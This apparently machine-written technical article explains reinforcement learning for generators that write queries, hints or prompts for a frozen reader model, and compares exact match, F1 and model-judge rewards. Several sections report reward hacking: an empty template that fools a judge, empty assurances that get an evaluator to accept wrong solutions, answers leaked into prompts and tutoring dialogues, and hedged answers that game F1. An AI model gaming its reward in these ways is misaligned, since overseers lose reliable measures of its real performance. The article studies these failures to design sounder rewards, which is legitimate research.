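# Training a Text Generator on a Frozen Model's Answers: Reward Design, Exploits and Anchoring

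## What does it mean to train a text generator on a frozen model's answers?

Training a text generator on a frozen model's answers is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts and a numerical score for each one steers its later behaviour. The method uses two language models, a generator and a reader. The generator is the model being trained, and it writes a text such as a search query, a hint or an instruction. The reader produces the final answer. It is frozen, meaning that its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, never change. After each attempt, the training program scores the reader's answer against a reference answer and uses the score to adjust the generator.

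This arrangement predates today's chatbots. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a model to rephrase quiz questions for a question-answering system whose internals it could not access. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rewrite queries for a web search, and ChatGPT answered using the results. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a fairly small model to write complete prompts for another model. Its prompts beat those of much larger commercial models on two of three benchmarks.

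### From question to score

Buck and colleagues use the example of a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that describes a sorcerer and former surgeon who travels by astral projection and teleportation. The clue is the input x, and the reference answer y is "Doctor Strange". The generator receives x and writes a text q, perhaps the query "comic book sorcerer former surgeon". Many systems then pass q to a retriever, a program that looks up documents and returns a few passages. The reader f receives the clue and the passages and gives an answer. A scoring function R compares that answer with y and, in the simplest case, returns 1 or 0. Other systems replace the retriever with a different tool or have nothing between the generator and the reader.

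Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not training the reader itself. Companies offer many large models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, and training models of that size takes more computing power than many users can afford. A third reason is that one reader often serves many systems, and retraining it for one job may make it worse for the others. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained generators to write advice for commercial models and found no loss on benchmarks outside the training task.

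A generator trained with one reader can also be used with another. Asawa and colleagues trained one on the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, then paired it with the stronger GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on a set of tax calculations rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set held only 25 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Training with a cheaper reader can save money, because the reader has to respond to every text the generator tries. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 200 training examples, 20 passes over them and eight attempts per example on each pass would require 32,000 calls, which they estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model.

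### Learning from a score alone

The trainer looks for generator weights θ that make the average score as high as possible:

maximise over θ: E[ R(f(x, q), y) ], where q ∼ π(· | x; θ)

Here π(q | x; θ) is the probability that the generator writes q when it receives x, and E is the average over training questions and texts sampled from the generator. If there is a retriever between the generator and the frozen model, f covers every step from query to answer.

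Ordinary neural-network training would work out how a small change in q alters the score and carry that information back through the reader. A closed reader does not allow this, and words do not change by small amounts anyway. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem. With the reader fixed, the score of a particular text does not depend on θ; only the probability of writing that text does. The direction in which to adjust the weights is therefore

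E[ R(f(x, q), y) · ∇ log π(q | x; θ) ]

The first factor is a number. The second is the change in weights that would make q more likely, which the trainer can compute inside the generator. Buck and colleagues used this estimator, known as REINFORCE, and noted that without gradients from the reader, the feedback on each text is noisy. To reduce the noise, they subtracted a baseline, the average score for the question.

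Suppose the generator writes four queries for the sorcerer clue, and the reader answers correctly after two of them. Those two score above the average of 0.5, so the trainer makes them more probable and the other two less probable. The scores don't show why the successful queries worked. In the simplest versions, every word of a text gets the same credit, so a useless word in a successful query becomes more probable along with the useful ones.

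Two algorithms dominate this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single update can shift the generator's probabilities and trains an additional network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO instead samples a group of texts for the same question, subtracts the group's mean score from each text's score, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

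If all texts in a group get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from that question. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success probability and G is the number of texts in the group. With p = 0.1 and G = 8, the chance is 43%, so hard questions often give no signal. In their own system, which trains only a query rewriter, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under a yes-or-no reward, compared with 44% under a graded reward. Singhal and colleagues dealt with a related problem by removing training questions on which the choice of prompt made no difference. On some benchmarks, this removed up to half the data.

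Many projects warm up the generator with supervised training on example outputs, so that it already writes usable queries or hints when reinforcement learning starts.

### What the reward measures

An end-task reward is a score computed from the reader's final answer and the reference answer, with no direct judgement of the generator's text. The usual ingredients of a reward are these:

- Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalisation (for instance, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles), and 0 otherwise.
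- F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The answer "Strange" has precision 1 and recall 1/2 against "Doctor Strange", so its F1 is 2/3 and its EM is 0.
- An answer-hit indicator checks whether the reference answer occurs as a string in the retrieved text. It scores the documents and ignores what the reader made of them.
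- A model judge is another language model that grades the answer, or sometimes the generator's text.

Trainers often add a term to the reward that does not depend on correctness, such as a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, a fixed copy of the generator that usually dates from before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two agree. A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to this divergence. It is the most common kind of anchoring, meaning any term or constraint that holds the generator near something fixed, such as its starting model or the original question. Bansal and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep their rewriter from producing degenerate text, while Singhal and colleagues set theirs to zero.

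These precautions guard against reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose the reward stands for. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports a simple case in which a generator was supposed to propose scientific ideas, and a judge model compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to output an empty template along the lines of "your answer here". The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes over the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0. The researchers noticed the exploit only when they read the top-scoring samples.

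That exploit depended on a judge that was easy to fool. A related experiment suggests that comparison with a reference answer removes much of the opportunity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator learned to persuade an evaluator to accept wrong solutions by adding empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. When the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answers for as few as 1% of the prompts, the collapse did not occur. A frozen reader scored against a reference is fairly safe in this respect, because the generator earns no reward for persuading it of something false.

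The central gap in the method is that the generator's text enters the objective only through the reader's answer. If two texts lead to the same answer, they earn the same end-task reward, whatever they contain. A query that finds good evidence scores 1, but so does a hint that states "Doctor Strange", a string of odd words that happens to trigger the right reply, or an irrelevant remark to a reader that would have answered correctly anyway. The hint is an example of answer leakage, in which the generator puts the answer itself into its text, so the reader need only copy it. The string of odd words is an example of language drift, in which the generator's text gradually departs from ordinary, meaningful language.

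Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the generator is for. Someone who wants only correct answers may not care how a query reads. But a leaked answer is a problem for a teacher who wants the pupil to do the thinking, and for anyone who hoped to benefit from a reader more capable than the generator.

### Three channels

How the generator can exploit the gap depends on its channel, the route by which it influences the reader.

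In the retrieval channel, the generator chooses which documents the reader receives, but the reader never sees the generator's own text. In *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, a trained searcher issues queries and selects documents, and a frozen reader then receives the original question with those documents. The generator cannot give the reader an answer directly or tell it how to phrase one, but it can write a guessed answer into the query so that the search returns pages that mention it. These pages may be good evidence, or they may contain the right name in an unrelated context. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined such "knowledge injection" in a query writer, although its reward came from retrieval results and no reader was involved. The query also does not have to be readable, as long as it retrieves good results.

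In the context channel, the reader receives the generator's text as advice, a prompt or a reworded question, so the generator can leak an answer by writing it directly in that text. Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *GPS*, trained a generator to write a separate prompt for each problem and found that it tended to solve the problem and put the solution in the prompt. This works well enough when the generator and reader are equally capable, but leakage did more harm as the prompts were given to larger readers, presumably because a strong reader that copies a weak generator's answer repeats its mistakes. The generator can also change the question in subtler ways. In Buck and colleagues' system, the reworded question replaces the original but the answer is still scored against the original, so a rewrite can change the meaning considerably as long as the answer stays the same. A single prompt for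 a whole task, as in RLPE, leaves far less room for leakage because it cannot contain the answers to future questions.

The dialogue channel lets the two models exchange several messages. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to help a fixed student model with mathematics problems. The main reward was the share of correct solutions the student produced after the conversation. With no penalty for poor teaching, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. The student's solve rate improved more with the trained tutor, so the training succeeded by the measured reward. A tutor could also use dialogue to leak the answer in ways a single message doesn't allow, by confirming the student's correct guess or by giving the solution in pieces that don't look like an answer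 when read alone.

### Agents that search and answer with the same weights

Much of the evidence on reward terms comes from a different kind of system. In Jin, Zeng and colleagues' *Search-R1* (2025), one model reasons, writes search queries, reads the results and gives the final answer, and it is rewarded when that answer exactly matches the reference. Training leaves out the retrieved passages, since the model did not write them, but covers everything the model did write, including the wording of the answer. The score can therefore rise because the model searches better or because it has learned to phrase answers as the reference does.

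An experiment in *s3* separates the two effects. Jiang, Xu and colleagues gave the documents that a trained Search-R1 model had retrieved to an untuned reader of the same size. By a lenient measure, which accepts any answer that contains the reference or satisfies a model judge, the untuned reader averaged 54.0% over six datasets, slightly above Search-R1's 52.7%. By exact match, the untuned reader scored 17.3% and Search-R1 scored 43.6%. The documents were just as useful to a reader that had never trained with them, and nearly all of Search-R1's exact-match advantage came from how it worded its answers.

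It is therefore reasonable to expect findings about search behaviour, and about which queries work well with a given search engine, to carry over to a frozen reader, but not the size of an exact-match gain. In the retrieval channel, the generator cannot change how the reader phrases its answers, so a strict reward may mark good searches as failures however long training lasts. In the context channel, the generator can write "reply with the name only", and the score may jump even though the reader has no new information.

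## How does the Rewrite-Retrieve-Read recipe work, and what did it gain?

A question that makes sense to a person can be a poor search query. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the question is which 2017 film stars two named actors and the youngest daughter of Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon. When this question was entered unchanged into the search engine Bing, the results did not contain the answer. The answer did appear when the query kept the names, the year and the word "film" but dropped the sentence structure.

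Rewrite-Retrieve-Read therefore puts a rewriting step before the search. It uses the retrieval channel. The generator writes a query, Bing runs it, and the frozen reader, usually ChatGPT, receives the original question with text from the pages found. The generator is T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, trained first with a supervised warm-up and then with reinforcement learning using PPO.

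### Warm-up on filtered queries

T5-large had not been trained to write search queries, so Ma and colleagues had ChatGPT write example queries for the training questions. They ran each query through the search engine and the reader, kept it only if the reader then answered correctly, and trained T5-large to reproduce the queries they kept. This left 37,500 of 90,400 examples on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts; 8,600 of 19,400 on AmbigNQ, whose questions carry added detail to make them unambiguous; and 6,000 of 13,000 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects.

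A correct answer is weak evidence that a query was good. Without search, ChatGPT matched the reference answer exactly on 32% of HotpotQA test questions and 42% of AmbigNQ test questions. Many of the queries that pass the filter therefore probably belong to questions the reader would have answered correctly anyway. The filter removes queries that mislead the reader, but it cannot distinguish queries that helped from those that made no difference.

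*Align Documents to Questions* (2026) applies a similar filter to a model that rewrites the retrieved documents, and adds a check that each rewrite stays faithful to its source. This check guards against answer leakage, since the reader model receives the rewritten text.

Some later projects skip the warm-up, but small models often still need it. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) explains that a small model unfamiliar with the required output format produces mostly invalid attempts, which all score zero and give GRPO no signal.

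### The reward

For open questions, Ma and colleagues score each attempt as follows:

R_lm = EM + λf · F1 + λh · Hit

Hit is +1 if the reference answer occurs in the retrieved text and −1 if it does not. The full reward subtracts a KL penalty:

R = R_lm − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

Here π_θ is the generator in training and π_0 is the warmed-up model. The appendix sets both weights, λf and λh, to 1.0. Before the KL penalty, the possible totals for the "Doctor Strange" question look like this:

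| Retrieved text | Reader's answer | EM | F1 | Hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | "Doctor Strange" | 1 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| Contains the answer | "Strange" | 0 | 0.67 | +1 | 1.67 |
| Contains the answer | Entirely wrong | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Lacks the answer | "Doctor Strange", from memory | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lacks the answer | Entirely wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Turning a miss into a hit adds two points, as much as turning an entirely wrong answer into an exact one. Half of the reward's range therefore depends on the documents alone, so the reward only partly measures end-task performance. The advantage is that a query earns credit for finding the right page even if the reader then misreads it. But a page also counts as a hit if it mentions the answer in an irrelevant context, which leaves the hit term open to gaming.

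The weight of the KL penalty, β, starts at 0.001 and adjusts during training towards a target divergence of 0.2:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − 0.2) / 0.2, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so a tenfold increase would take about 116 adjustments in the same direction. At the target divergence and the starting weight, the penalty is 0.0002. Even if the program applied that penalty to each of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in a query, the total would be 0.004, while the reward ranges over four points. The penalty may therefore have had little influence on what the generator wrote.

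For multiple-choice questions, the reward was EM alone, again with the KL penalty.

### Gains in accuracy

Ma and colleagues compared the trained generator with three alternatives: no retrieval, plain retrieval with the original question as the query, and a "prompted rewriter", in which ChatGPT writes the queries without any training. The EM scores, in per cent, were:

| Test set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Prompted rewriter | Trained rewriter |
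|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32.36 | 30.47 | 32.80 | 34.38 |
| AmbigNQ | 42.10 | 45.80 | 46.40 | 47.80 |
| PopQA | 41.94 | 43.20 | 46.00 | 45.72 |

The HotpotQA result is the most secure. The trained rewriter beat plain retrieval by 3.9 points on about 7,400 questions, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. However, the reader scored lower with plain retrieval than with no retrieval, and about half of the gain only makes up for that loss. Compared with no retrieval, the trained rewriter gained 2.0 points.

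The other two test sets are much smaller. AmbigNQ results come from 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the 2.0-point gain over plain retrieval is weak evidence of improvement at best. On PopQA, the prompted rewriter beat the trained one by two questions out of 714. A small model learned to write queries for ChatGPT about as well as ChatGPT could, and somewhat better on HotpotQA, which is useful because the small model takes far less compute to run.

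Some PopQA questions are best answered without a search, which a rewriter can skip by outputting "None". Ma and colleagues suggest that the PopQA result was weaker because ChatGPT was better than T5 at recognising the questions it could answer from memory. The reward may have made this harder for T5 to learn. If the program scored an empty search as a miss, as the formula implies, a correct answer without retrieval earned 1, while a correct answer with a hit earned 3.

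On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the trained rewriter was tested only with a smaller reader, Vicuna-13B. It beat plain retrieval by 0.6 to 4.1 points in all four subject groups, but the prompted rewriter scored higher than it did in two.

### More hits than correct answers

For AmbigNQ, Ma and colleagues also report the hit ratio, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the reference answer. It was 76.4% with plain retrieval, 77.5% with the prompted rewriter and 82.2% with the trained one. Over plain retrieval, the trained rewriter gained 5.8 points in hit ratio, which counts directly toward the reward, but only 2.0 in EM.

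When plain retrieval found the answer, the reader's EM was 58.4%. Since its overall EM was 45.8%, it must have scored about 5% when the answer was missing. If the additional 5.8 points of hits had been as useful as the old ones, EM would have risen by about 3.1 points, which is about one point more than it did. The questions on which plain retrieval fails may be harder, or some of the new pages may mention the answer without supporting it. With 1,000 questions, the difference could also be chance.

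The hit ratio also depended on how the system extracted text from the web. During training on AmbigNQ, it opened the pages that Bing listed and kept the paragraphs that best matched the query according to BM25, a standard keyword score. When Ma and colleagues used the short snippets from Bing's results page instead, the trained rewriter's hit ratio fell to 73.4%. Plain retrieval fell further, to 61.1%, so the rewriter's lead grew from 5.8 to 12.3 points. The rewriter's drop is therefore not clear evidence that it had become too specialised. Ma and colleagues give no EM for the trained rewriter with snippets on AmbigNQ, so it is unclear whether the reader benefited.

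Both versions relied on Bing, and a change of retriever can do much more harm. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) trained separate rewriters for different retrievers, with a reward based on search results and without using a reader. On a retriever for documents with images, the original questions scored 73.8 on NDCG@3, which measures how well the top three results are ranked. The rewriter trained for that retriever raised the score to 82.1. Two rewriters trained for other retrievers lowered it to about 42, although a third raised it to 77.6.

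### What the experiments leave open

Ma and colleagues did not repeat the training with F1, Hit and the KL penalty removed in turn. They also did not look for exploits, for instance by counting queries that already contain a guessed answer. Their results tables have no separate score for the warmed-up model, so only the validation curves, which rise unevenly from that starting point, indicate that reinforcement learning added something. The results therefore support the recipe as a whole but do not show which parts are necessary.

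*AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) tested the parts of a different reward. Its 7-billion-parameter generator plans a series of searches for a frozen 32-billion-parameter reader, which also sees the generator's reasoning. A model judges the answers instead of EM, because different readers phrase correct answers differently. The reward combines the correctness of the answer with a rating of the search process, and deducts half a point if the reader could have answered without the generator's help.

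Average accuracy over seven datasets was 59.7% with the full reward and 58.8% without the process rating. Without the deduction it was 50.6%, below the 54.7% of an untrained planner. That drop is hard to interpret because the deduction is the same for every attempt at a given question, so it cannot change which attempts score best. Unstable training may explain the drop just as well as any benefit of the deduction does.

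### Larger generators and domain knowledge

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, tried the recipe with a larger generator, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept Ma and colleagues' reward weights and KL settings, but used a different retriever and GPT-4o mini as the reader. On a Chinese securities exam, accuracy was 40.4% with the trained generator, compared with 42.8% when the same model wrote queries without this training. The trained version also did worse than the untrained one on questions about course syllabuses and matched it on financial questions. On a general test set, it scored below three systems that did no rewriting.

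This result is inconclusive evidence against the method. Wang and colleagues ran the recipe as a baseline for their own system, with settings chosen for a model about a tenth of the size, and the exam test had only about 270 questions. Still, it shows that the original gains do not automatically carry over to a larger generator.

Their own rewriter first continues ordinary language-model training on documents from the field, then learns from example queries that GPT-4o wrote with the correct answers in view. It does not learn from the reader's answers. Together, the two steps raised accuracy on the securities exam to 62.2%, compared with 48.9% for the first step alone and 52.6% for the second alone. The documents teach the rewriter the field's vocabulary, such as the regulations' term "immediate family members" where a user writes "my wife and I". Reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach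 unfamiliar terms, because a reward can make a query that uses them more likely only if the generator already produces such a query now and then.

### Changes to the reward and the training

*MaFeRw* (2024) kept a small T5 generator and PPO but added separately trained models to score the query, the retrieved documents and the final answer. Many rewriters from 2025 and 2026 have 4 to 7 billion parameters and use GRPO instead of PPO. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the answering model together with the rewriter on a shared F1 reward. Because the answering model is not frozen, the paper's scores need the same caution as Search-R1's.

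*QAgent* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also changes the balance between documents and answers. It trains a search agent first on the agent's own answers and then on those of a frozen reader, because late in the first stage the agent gained more from using information well than from finding it. The second-stage reward is EM + 0.5 · Hit, with no F1 term. With a 3-billion-parameter reader, the agent's documents gave an average EM of 29.2%, compared with 23.9% for plain retrieval. In *QAgent*, Hit covers the agent's whole record, including its reasoning, so the agent can earn that part of the reward by writing the answer itself.

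*Learning User-Aware Recall* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts even more weight on retrieval. Its rewriter searches records of a user's past conversations, in which human annotators have marked the relevant passages. The rewriter did best with a weight of 0.8 on finding those passages and 0.2 on the answer. Training raised F1 only modestly, from 41.3 to 43.2, but it used just 152 questions from one conversation. Other papers make the retrieval term more informative. Bansal and colleagues replace the yes-or-no hit with a score that rises when more passages contain the answer and when those passages rank higher. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues) rewards only the improvement over plain retrieval.

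*Rewrite What Matters* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used only the frozen reader's accuracy as its reward. Its 7-billion-parameter generator works through the context channel and rewrites questions in many languages. When the generator could rewrite freely, training collapsed, and the reader's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 64.9%, slightly below the 65.2% for the original questions. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when the generator had to choose from a list of operations, such as translating key terms or separating the conditions of a problem. This generator also improved the results of other readers.

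Reinforcement learning also needs a generator whose reward can still rise. In *Re³Rank* (2026), a generator writes reasoning that helps a frozen model rank documents. Before reinforcement learning, its standard output received an average reward of 0.920, and the best of eight attempts was only 0.019 higher. In 73% of the groups of eight attempts, every attempt received the same reward. Further training moved the generator away from its starting point without improving the rankings.

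## How do exact match, F1 and model judges behave as rewards?

When the answer score marks a correct answer as wrong, the generator gets no reward for a good query or hint. Training can also make wrong answers more common if the score accepts them. Exact match (EM), F1 and model judges make different mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on how far the generator can influence the reader's wording.

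### How the scores treat the same answer

Let a be the reader's answer and y the reference, both after normalisation. Write |a| and |y| for their lengths in words and c for the number of words they share. Then:

EM = 1 if a = y, otherwise 0

F1 = 2c / (|a| + |y|)

The second formula combines precision, c/|a|, and recall, c/|y|. A more lenient test, containment, gives 1 if y occurs anywhere in a. The answer-hit indicator uses the same string test, but on the retrieved documents instead of the reader's answer.

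With "Doctor Strange" as the reference, the scores are:

| Reader's answer | Correct? | EM | F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor Strange" | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The clue describes Doctor Strange" | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Dr Strange" | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Doctor Doom" | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Doctor Strange or Doctor Doom" | Undecided | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

EM rejects two correct answers because of their wording. F1 gives "Dr Strange" and "Doctor Doom" the same score, although only one is right. The problem is clearer with dates, where "3 May 1961" gets an F1 of 0.67 when the reference is "3 May 1951". In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also object that EM is too strict about wording and that F1 can be high for a false answer that shares words with the reference.

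All of these scores also depend on finding the answer in the reader's output. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that failed, describes a test in which a mathematics model reached its 512-token limit before giving its final answer. The scoring program took a number from the middle of the working instead, which made the model look broken. With a longer limit and a program that accepted only a clearly marked final answer, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 89.5% before training. Verma also recommends comparing numbers by value, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

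### Why F1 favours hedging

Suppose a reader thinks that "Paris" and "Lyon" are equally likely to be the answer to a question. It can name one city or both:

| Answer | Expected EM | Expected F1 | Expected containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Paris, Lyon" | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The double answer always contains one correct word out of two, so its F1 is 2 · 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3, whichever city is right. The reader's expected score rises by a third, even though it has no new information.

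Naming two answers can raise expected F1 even when one is more likely than the other. If the reader gives its first choice probability p and its second choice probability q, naming only the first has an expected F1 of p, while naming both has an expected F1 of ⅔(p + q). Naming both is better whenever q is more than half of p. A reader that gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 40% therefore gets its highest expected F1 by naming both.

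The advantage of hedging is sensitive to small changes in wording. "Paris or Lyon" has three words, which brings the F1 down to 0.5, no better than a guess. With two-word names that share no word, such as "Marie Curie or Lise Meitner", the word "or" lowers the score less, and hedging still beats guessing, at 0.57 against 0.5. If the names share a word, as "Doctor Strange" and "Doctor Doom" do, even a wrong guess scores 0.5. Naming one then has an expected F1 of 0.75, so hedging lowers the score. Containment doesn't penalize extra words, so a reader could list ten candidates and get full marks if one of them was right.

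A model that both searches and answers can learn to hedge by giving several answers, because training changes how it phrases them. A frozen reader cannot learn this, so an upstream generator can gain reward from hedging only if its channel lets it influence the reader's wording. In the context or dialogue channel, it could write "list every plausible answer, separated by commas", which would raise F1 without adding any information. In the retrieval channel, it can pass on documents that leave several answers plausible, but it cannot tell the reader to list them.

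### Did ZeroSearch really use exact match?

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report what looks like hedging under EM in *ZEROSEARCH*. They trained one model to both write search queries and answer questions, while another language model imitated the search engine. In early experiments with EM as the reward, the trained model often produced very long answers, which Sun and colleagues interpret as an attempt to include the correct answer somewhere. They switched to F1, which penalizes extra words. For example, a ten-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores only 0.18.

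This explanation fits a containment test, which accepts a long answer that includes the reference, but not strict EM, which scores such an answer 0. The early reward was most likely a containment test under the name of exact match, though the paper does not say so. For the final evaluation, it defines EM strictly. Such loose naming is not unusual. Verma mentions a competing system whose "cover-EM" is a similarly lenient measure and estimates that it inflates scores by 5 to 15 percentage points.

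The episode is therefore weak evidence against EM as a training reward. It also doesn't show how much F1 helped, because Sun and colleagues used F1 for all the reinforcement-learning systems they compared.

### Does F1 or exact match train a better model?

Two studies from 2026 compared the rewards directly and reached opposite results. In both, one model searched and answered, as in Search-R1.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with PPO and tested it on seven sets of questions. The average scores were:

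| Training reward | Average EM | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

The model trained on exact match scored higher than the one trained on F1, even when both were measured by F1. Early in training, the F1 model gave slightly longer answers, averaging 2.85 in length against 2.42, which could be hedging or just extra wording. The larger problem was that the F1 model stopped answering. Its score fell along with the share of questions it answered, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady.

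Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one, so the model had no reason to attempt a hard question. They added two small penalties:

R = F1 − 0.1 · [no search] − 0.1 · [no answer]

Each bracket is 1 if the model left out that step and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer after a search now earned 0, while a search with no answer earned −0.1. The model resumed answering, and its average EM rose to 0.429. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.297 with the EM reward, 0.288 with F1 and 0.321 with F1 plus penalties.

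The penalties clearly helped, but the explanation is incomplete. EM also gives a missing answer and a wrong answer the same zero, and it gives no partial credit that might encourage an attempt, so a model trained on EM should, if anything, have more reason to stop answering. Xu and colleagues' examples include a model trained on EM, with a different prompt, that ended up refusing to answer. Giving up is therefore a risk with either reward, and the experiments don't show why F1 triggered it in this case. They also don't show that F1 is the better reward once the model keeps answering, because no run combined EM with the same penalties.

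Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found that EM was a worse reward than F1. They used GRPO to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds per reward. After at most 180 steps, a little over half a pass through the training data, average EM on seven test sets was 0.271 with the EM reward and 0.305 with F1, compared with 0.092 for the untrained model. Of the three rewards in the study, EM came last with every seed. If the choice of reward made no difference, the probability of this would be 1 in 27 (about 4%) for a reward named in advance, and 1 in 9 (11%) for any of the three. When the runs continued for longer, EM came last with only two of the three seeds, so slower early learning may partly explain its lower scores.

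A likely reason is that exact matches were rare. At the start of training, about 4.5% of attempts matched exactly, and GRPO compared five attempts per question. At that rate, all five attempts would fail on at least 79% of questions, which would then give no training signal. F1 can still rank failed attempts by how many words they share with the reference. Jayadas and colleagues propose this mechanism but did not record how much the rewards varied among the five attempts at each question.

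The EM model's weakness was that it failed to finish more of its attempts, 22.8% on questions that combine several facts, compared with 12.7% for the F1 model. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the number at which every model did best, the EM model was slightly more accurate, at 38.6% against 37.8%.

In both studies, the results depended mainly on whether the model gave an answer at all. Xu and colleagues' F1 model stopped answering, and Jayadas and colleagues' EM model often ran out of room before it could answer. The algorithms may explain part of the disagreement, because PPO estimates its baseline with a separate network and can still learn from a question on which every attempt fails. Jayadas and colleagues say it is still unclear when F1 training will lead a model to stop answering. They also cite R1-Searcher, an earlier system in which F1 did better than EM with a 7-billion-parameter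 model, although that comparison used only one seed.

Most of this difference disappears with a frozen reader, because its tendency to answer does not change during training. The nearest equivalent is a generator that learns to write empty or unusable queries, and a small penalty for these would be a reasonable precaution. Tied scores are still a problem. If the reader's answers rarely match the reference exactly, most queries score zero under EM, and the generator has little to learn from even when its queries differ in quality.

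### Extra terms can raise the reward on their own

Jayadas and colleagues also tested a reward that equaled F1 when F1 was above zero. When F1 was zero, the model still received 0.1 if its output had the right format.

For one seed, the highest values reached during training were:

| Training reward | Highest reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
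| F1 with format minimum | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The version with the format minimum had the highest reward and the lowest rate of exact matches. At the first measurement, all three models matched the reference on 4.5% to 4.8% of attempts, but their average rewards were already 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Comparing only the rewards would make models that were about equally accurate look very different.

The format minimum did no clear harm. Average EM on the test questions was 0.307 with it and 0.305 without it, and results varied much more than that between seeds. It may have helped the model finish its attempts, since the model left only 5.0% of them unfinished on multi-fact questions. Wan and colleagues found format rewards unnecessary for their larger model. The format minimum is probably most useful for a small generator that still often makes formatting errors.

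Verma describes a more harmful case, in which a 4-billion-parameter search agent's EM accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% during training while its reward held at about 0.50. According to the detailed account of the run, F1 was only one of five terms in the reward, although an early chapter attributes the fall to an "F1 reward". The agent also earned points when the words of its answer appeared in the retrieved passages, and lost points for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. It could maintain or raise its total reward by improving on those four terms while its answers got worse. The case is therefore evidence about adding reward terms together, and only weak evidence about F1 alone. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

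Verma's remedy was to make the other terms count only when the answer was at least partly correct:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

Here B is the sum of the other four terms, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The multiplier F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An agent can therefore no longer earn anything by searching tidily if its answer is entirely wrong. But the multiplier has the same weakness as F1, so "Doctor Doom" would still receive 31% of B.

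Verma also tried training the agent on F1 alone, without the extra terms, but it searched far too often and training collapsed after about 600 steps. This agent wrote both the searches and the answers, but added terms are just as risky for a generator with a frozen reader, because a bonus for short queries or tidy formatting can rise while the reader's answers get worse.

### What a model judge repairs

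A model judge that has the question and the reference can mark "Dr Strange" correct and "Doctor Doom" wrong. It can also accept a correct answer written as a full sentence without giving credit for every wrong answer that shares a word with the reference.

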